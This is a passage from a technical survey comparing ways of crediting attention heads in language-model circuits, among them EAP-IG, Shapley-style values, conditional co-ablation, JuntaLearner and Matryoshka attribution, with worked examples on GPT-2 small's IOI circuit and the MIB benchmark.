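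Running integrated gradients on one head at a time also changes the quantity being estimated. If only that head's activation moves from a to a′, integrating the gradient along the path gives M(a′) − M(a), the effect of swapping that activation alone. Estimating the Aumann–Shapley value requires moving all the components together.

### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG uses a different path. It runs the network on blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A connection's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the average gradient at the receiving component over m blends (they use m = 5). Averaging over several blends helps with flat gradients and also allows a score based on KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the clean ones. That divergence is at its minimum on the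 clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP cannot use it.

With so few blends, their placement affects the accuracy of the result. The original method uses t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, which requires no extra computation and makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps. For example, the exact average of U's slope, 2t − t², is 2/3. The original points give 0.76, and the midpoints give 0.67.

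EAP-IG does not compute Aumann–Shapley values of the components, despite its name. Heads respond differently to blended embeddings, so their outputs need not change in equal proportion, as Aumann–Shapley values require. The gradient for each component also includes its effects through later components. If U feeds P and both respond linearly, EAP-IG assigns the full effect of 1 to each, for a total of 2, while their Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values are ½ each. In a fully linear network, EAP-IG gives the effect of swapping each component alone, which matches the Shapley values only if no component feeds another.

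Blending the components' own outputs is possible but slower. A method by Marks and colleagues does this properly by working through the layers one at a time, with m passes for each. Hanna and colleagues also tested an alternative that needs very little compute, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. Applied to a whole head, this method estimates the mean of the head's noising and denoising scores, which is its two-player Shapley value.

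The table gives costs per prompt for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, unless it states otherwise.

| Rule | Passes needed | Estimator | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 145 forward | Ablate each head in turn | Hidden backups |
| Single removal, approximate | 2 forward, 1 backward | Attribution patching | Curved or flat responses |
| Shapley, ten heads | 1,024 forward | Every coalition | Choice of prompts |
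| Shapley, all heads | 145 forward per order, about a million in the worked case | Random orders | Sampling noise, large next to small credits |
| Shapley, top filters only | Under 10,000 samples for most filters of the face classifier | Bandit with truncation | Ignored effects in damaged networks |
| Banzhaf | 10,000 forward for a standard error of about 0.01 | Sample reuse or regression | Noise from the other heads |
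| Owen, by layer | About 100 million forward, or 145 per sampled order | Every permitted coalition, or random orders | Sampling noise, choice of groups |
| Myerson | One forward per connected coalition | Graph search or tensor-network surrogate | Wrong graph, poorly fitted surrogate |
| Upstream-first | 49,141 forward | Every permitted coalition | Choice of order |
| Aumann–Shapley | One forward and one backward per step | Integrated gradients on all heads together | Behavior at partial strength, too few steps |
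| EAP-IG scores | 6 forward, 5 backward | Gradients on blended embeddings | Uneven movement of heads, double counting in series |

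## How methods disagree on known circuits

Researchers need a circuit they already understand, such as the IOI circuit, to see how much the choice of method matters. Aghilar and colleagues measured the logit difference, which serves as the worth, for all 1,024 coalitions of ten of the circuit's heads. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with unrelated names, and they left the other 134 heads running in every coalition. These measurements are enough to exactly compute most of the values defined so far.

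### How far the credits can differ

Aghilar and colleagues published each head's smallest and largest marginal contributions, though they did not compute Shapley or Banzhaf values. A head's Shapley, Banzhaf, Owen and upstream-first values must all lie between these two extremes, because each is a weighted average of the head's marginal contributions, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The effect of removing only that head lies in the same range, since it is the marginal contribution to a single coalition.

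| Head | Role | Smallest contribution | On its own | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
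| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads get positive credit under every such rule. For the three name movers and head 4.11, even the sign of the credit depends on the rule. This is doubtful for 4.11, because its minimum is so close to zero that it may be noise. The name movers' ranges clearly include zero, even though these heads write the answer.

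The ranges also determine the order of only 4 of the 45 pairs of heads. Head 9.6 must rank below 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 5.5, because its largest contribution is smaller than their smallest. The ranges of the other 41 pairs overlap, so the published numbers don't determine their order. The Shapley value gives a tenth of its weight to a head's contribution on its own, which narrows the head's range slightly. For 9.6 the range becomes −1.08 to 0.19, so its value could still be negative or positive.

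On its own, head 9.6 performs close to its best and head 10.0 close to its worst. A rule that puts most of its weight on very small coalitions therefore ranks 9.6 above 10.0. Noising reverses this order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured noising scores of −0.47 for 9.6 and 0.38 for 10.0.

Aghilar and colleagues attribute head 9.6's negative minimum to its being a backup, but Wang and colleagues classified it as one of the three primary name movers. The minimum may instead be negative because the negative name movers suppress the right name more when 9.6 writes it more strongly. The negative name movers were not players, so they ran in every coalition.

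The contributions in the "on its own" column also differ sharply from denoising scores, although both measure one head with others switched off. Head 9.9 gets −0.05 here, while its denoising score of 2.575 is the highest in the model. Denoising inserts the output that 9.9 computed with the S-inhibition heads' help, whereas in this game 9.9 runs without them. Aghilar and colleagues call their score activation patching and conclude that activation patching misses 9.9, which is true of their version but not of denoising with clean outputs.

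### Pairs of heads and a larger game

For pairs, the paper's text sometimes contradicts its tables, which seem more reliable. One caption states that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but the table below it shows more synergy than redundancy for pairs of name movers and for pairs of S-inhibition heads. The appendix names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, whose synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.193. But the four pairs of 5.5 with an S-inhibition head have an average excess of 0.380, so at least one pair must have an excess of 0.380 or more.

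Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, a game with 67 million coalitions. If they sampled these coalitions, as they probably did given the number, they may have missed the smallest contribution, and the true ranges could be wider. The ranges they found already include zero for 19 of the 26 heads. Pairs of name movers are now slightly more redundant than synergistic (0.236 against 0.203), partly because they count head 10.10 as a name mover.

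These 26 heads match the ones that Wang and colleagues identified, except that heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 replace three of the backups, including 10.2, whose effect grew sixfold when the name movers were removed. The larger game is therefore weak evidence about backups.

Pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head show how suppression can look like redundancy. In these pairs, redundancy exceeds synergy by an average of 0.877, but neither head can replace the other. The S-inhibition heads help the name movers write "Mary", which gives the negative name movers more to suppress. On their own, the two negative name movers raise the logit difference by 1.05 and 1.17, while their lowest contributions are −2.02 and −1.53.

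### Finding backups by removing the name movers

Aghilar and colleagues' method considers many coalitions. Gong and colleagues use only two for each head, chosen to reveal backups. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set S of primary heads that the researcher supplies. It measures the effect of removing another head u from the intact model and again after S is gone:

score(u) = E(removing u after S) − E(removing u alone).

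E measures the size of the resulting change in the logits. For each prompt and position, it is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model. Raising all logits equally doesn't change E, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose P is the primary head in the three-head example, and we measure the effect of removing a head by the loss of worth. Removing B causes no loss while P is present but a loss of 1 once P is gone, so B's score is the difference, 1. Removing U causes a loss of 1 in both cases, so U's score is 0. If the researcher had supplied B as the primary head instead, P would score 1. The method can identify the substitute for a given head, but it doesn't show which of the two was writing the answer.

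The growth in a head's effect is the sum of all the interactions, of any order, that link the head to the primary set. The method gets this sum without measuring the interactions separately. With the three name movers as the primary set, measuring the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 forward passes per prompt.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a random backup head outranks a random non-backup head. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

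| Model state used for scoring | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Intact | Removing each head | 0.603 |
| Intact | Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Intact | Attribution patching with parts of the gradient dropped | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Size of each head's effect | 0.758 |
| Name movers removed | Gradient | 0.767 |
| Both | Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. Replacing the probability-weighted measure of effect size with a plain sum of squares still gives 0.905, and a gradient method that compares both states reaches 0.938. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, is 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation therefore still ranks some heads near the top that are not on the list of backups.

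The list favors this approach, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that compensated. A score closer to their original procedure does even better, at 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare.

The conditional co-ablation result also conflicts with Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that backups 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect with and without the name movers. If those three ranked at random and the other five ranked perfectly, the AUC would be only about 0.81, so at least some of the three must rank better than chance under conditional co-ablation. The two studies remove heads differently, and one measures changes across the whole vocabulary while the other compares only the two names, so removing the name movers could increase a head's effect in one study and not in the other.

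The controls suggest that the method detects more than general damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the logits. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. In another test, they removed the name movers and kept the outputs of the heads the method selected at their intact values, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference then fell sharply. The method's scores also matched measured self-repair in 11 of 12 cases outside the main test.

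### Holding possible backups still

A researcher who doesn't know the primary heads can't use conditional co-ablation directly. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead build on Halpern's idea of holding part of what happened fixed. They corrupt a set of heads and pin some downstream components, which they call witnesses, at their clean-run values. Since it is usually unclear which components to pin, they average over random choices.

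Suppose P writes the answer in the three-head example, B comes after P, and we pin each downstream head with probability ½.

- Corrupting P has no effect if B can respond, but destroys the answer if B is pinned. P's average effect is ½.
- Corrupting U destroys the answer unless P is pinned, in which case P still writes it. U's average effect is also ½.
- Corrupting B has no effect, because B wrote nothing and P is not downstream of it.

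The credits of ½, ½ and 0 distinguish the working head from its backup, because the pinned outputs record what each head did in the clean run. The method is ordinary noising when nothing is pinned, but if everything downstream is pinned, it measures only the direct effect and gives U no credit.

In the real circuit, corrupting the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. With witnesses, the name movers had the larger value, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

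Averaging over many sets and witnesses requires too many runs for a large model, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Each head has an adjustable score that affects how often it is drawn. At each step, the program corrupts several random sets of heads, measures the damage, and raises the scores of heads that belong to damaging sets. The sets shrink as training proceeds, from 20 heads to one in GPT-2 small and from 142 to seven in Llama-3.1-8B. The gradients recorded during training determine the final ranking.

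### Measures of a good circuit

To compare rankings, the researchers treated the top heads in each ranking as a circuit. They evaluated circuits of different sizes on faithfulness and two new measures.

- **Kill:** the damage from corrupting the circuit itself, as a share of the damage from corrupting all the candidate heads.
- **Net:** kill on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

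If v(S) is the worth of a coalition and C is the circuit, then

faithfulness = v(C) / v(N),

kill = [v(N) − v(N without C)] / v(N).

In the three-head example, {P, B} has a kill of 1 because removing both writers destroys the answer, and a faithfulness of 0 because they can't produce it without U. For the IOI circuit, the group ablations by Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply a kill of 4.75/3.68 = 1.29 and a faithfulness of 2.24/3.68 = 0.61.

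*Slaying the Hydra* combines three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with five tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box). Each score in the table is an average over circuit sizes, with extra weight for small circuits and no credit for exceeding 1. "Signed" rankings put helpful heads first, while the others use only the size of the effect. The "worst" columns give the lowest score among the 15 model-task combinations.

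| Method | Kill, mean | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, worst | Net, mean | Net, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
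| Noising one head at a time | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The tuned version looks best partly because its settings were chosen separately for each task and measure, based on the scores they achieved. The default version uses one configuration per model and barely beats noising each head alone on average, although it beats every baseline on Llama when all five tasks are pooled. So the failures of single-head scores on IOI don't carry over to these averages. Keeping the sign of the effect matters more than switching from noising to JuntaLearner. Ranking heads by effect size alone can put suppressors, such as the negative name movers, near the top, and corrupting those improves the behavior.

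Witnesses contribute even less to these results. None of the three default configurations pins any, so any advantage these configurations have comes from testing heads in sets. Pinning everything downstream lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it reduced kill and faithfulness but improved net, and the best configuration by net used witnesses on every task. One likely reason for the drops is that the evaluation lets all the remaining heads recompute. A score that blocks compensation identifies the heads that produced the behavior in the clean run, which may not be the heads whose removal does the most damage.

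Unlike exact noising, JuntaLearner doesn't need more runs when a model has more heads. On Llama, with 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. On the two smaller models, exact noising took only seconds or minutes, and JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower.

### Matryoshka attribution and the MIB benchmark

Matryoshka attribution has the best worst-case faithfulness in the table but does poorly on net. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking to preserve behavior when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. At each step, the method picks a random circuit size k and gives component i the strength

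α(i) = σ(s(i) + c),

where s(i) is its learned score, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is a constant that makes the strengths add up to k. Each component writes a blend of its current output and its corrupted output in that proportion. The method then adjusts the scores to improve the answer. The circuits are nested like Russian dolls, because a component's strength can only rise as k grows.

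All the scores start at zero, so every component initially has the same strength. Equal strengths lie on the diagonal path that integrated gradients follows when all the components change together. Arora and colleagues prove that, after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores match integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and the weighting of the path. Further training moves the scores away from those values, so the final scores satisfy no efficiency axiom.

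The method leads the circuit track of MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests four models on tasks including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Its average score is 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the network. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits produce a much larger logit difference than the full model. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that suppress the right answer.

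MIB also has a measure that penalizes any departure from the full model's behavior, and it reverses the ranking. Out of a possible 12 across the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner gets 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution gets 1.0. These figures come from Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, who developed JuntaLearner, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge the same flaw in the main score. They also note that the main score gives little weight to small circuits. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it.

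Matryoshka attribution still leads on faithfulness in MIB when the average gives more weight to small circuits and caps faithfulness at 1. JuntaLearner leads on kill and net under all three ways of averaging. In the 15 combinations of the earlier comparison, its default version won 12 on kill and 13 on net, while Matryoshka attribution won eight on faithfulness. Each method does best on the intervention it trains with, which is corrupting everything outside the circuit for Matryoshka attribution and corrupting the circuit itself for JuntaLearner.

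A method can also score high on kill by selecting heads that many tasks need. On Qwen3, signed EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads for different tasks overlapped more than twice as much as those found by exact noising. A researcher using this ranking to switch off one behavior would do more harm than good.

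### Approximations that miss parts of a circuit

Some disagreement comes from estimating the same quantity in different ways. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attribution patching, an approximation, with exact patching for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Attribution patching found most of the important heads but ordered the many weak ones poorly.

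Methods don't always agree more closely on smaller models. Zhang and Wang compared how attribution patching and exact patching rank attention heads, and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) ranging from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for a factual task in Gemma-2-2B. A correlation of 0.35 means the two methods order about a third of all pairs of heads differently. Arora and colleagues compared their method with the weaker gradient methods on MIB and found that they disagreed mainly about MLP blocks and much less about attention heads. Comparing only heads may therefore make the methods look more consistent than they are.

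An approximation can also lose a whole stage of a circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that EAP fails to recover all four S-inhibition heads when it keeps only a small circuit. Using EAP only to discard the least promising connections, then searching more carefully among the rest, preserved all four. The paper attributes EAP's failure to the heads' low individual importance, but that importance depends on the direction of the test. Head 8.6, for example, looks unimportant under denoising but not under noising.

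Methods can also return different circuits without disagreeing about what the network computes. In the three-head example, a search for the smallest faithful circuit could return {U, P} or {U, B}. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real models. They extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, even across repeated searches on the same kind of tokens. But connections found only with one kind of token usually helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

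The evaluation method can hide such differences. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real differences by training six small models to follow two rules with different components. The tests detected the difference in all six.

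### The missing test of Shapley values

No published study appears to compare Shapley, Banzhaf, Owen or Myerson values for the attention heads of a known language-model circuit, though several come close. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses Shapley values on the IOI task, but only for the channels inside one head. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) uses Shapley values of whole heads to find parts of multilingual models that serve particular languages, and improves performance across languages by removing some heads. Fekete and Bjerva also assign values to whole heads, but on grammatical tasks without known circuits. *Agents that Matter* defines single removal and the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values side by side, but its players are AI agents.

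*Slaying the Hydra* comes close to a Shapley ranking without describing it as one. Besides JuntaLearner, it has a slower procedure that corrupts random sets of heads. For each set size, the procedure takes the average damage from sets that contain a head and subtracts the average damage from sets of the same size that don't. It then averages these differences over the set sizes. If it pins no witnesses and uses every size from 1 to n − 1, the expected score is

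score(i) = n/(n − 1) · [φ(i) − v(N)/n],

where φ(i) is the head's Shapley value and v(N) is the damage from corrupting all n heads.

This follows from writing the Shapley value φ(i) as the mean, over set sizes from 0 to n − 1, of the average change when i joins a set of that size. The sets with i then have sizes 1 to n, and the sets without i have sizes 0 to n − 1. Pairing the averages for sets of equal size leaves only the empty set, which does no damage, and the full set, which contributes v(N). So nφ(i) equals v(N) plus the sum of the n − 1 differences that the procedure averages.

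A head's score is its Shapley value minus the average Shapley value, scaled up slightly, so ranking heads by score or by Shapley value gives the same order. In the three-head example, U gets 3/2 · (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/2, and P and B get −1/4 each. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues used random sampling only to compare rankings on the smaller models. They reported kill, faithfulness and net for the trained rankings, not for the sampled ones.

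A direct test wouldn't need any new runs of GPT-2 small. A researcher could use the 1,024 worths that Aghilar and colleagues measured to calculate the Shapley and Banzhaf values of their ten heads, and the Owen and Myerson values for any chosen grouping or graph. The same data would show how much of the behavior each rule's top heads preserve, and how much is lost when those heads are removed.
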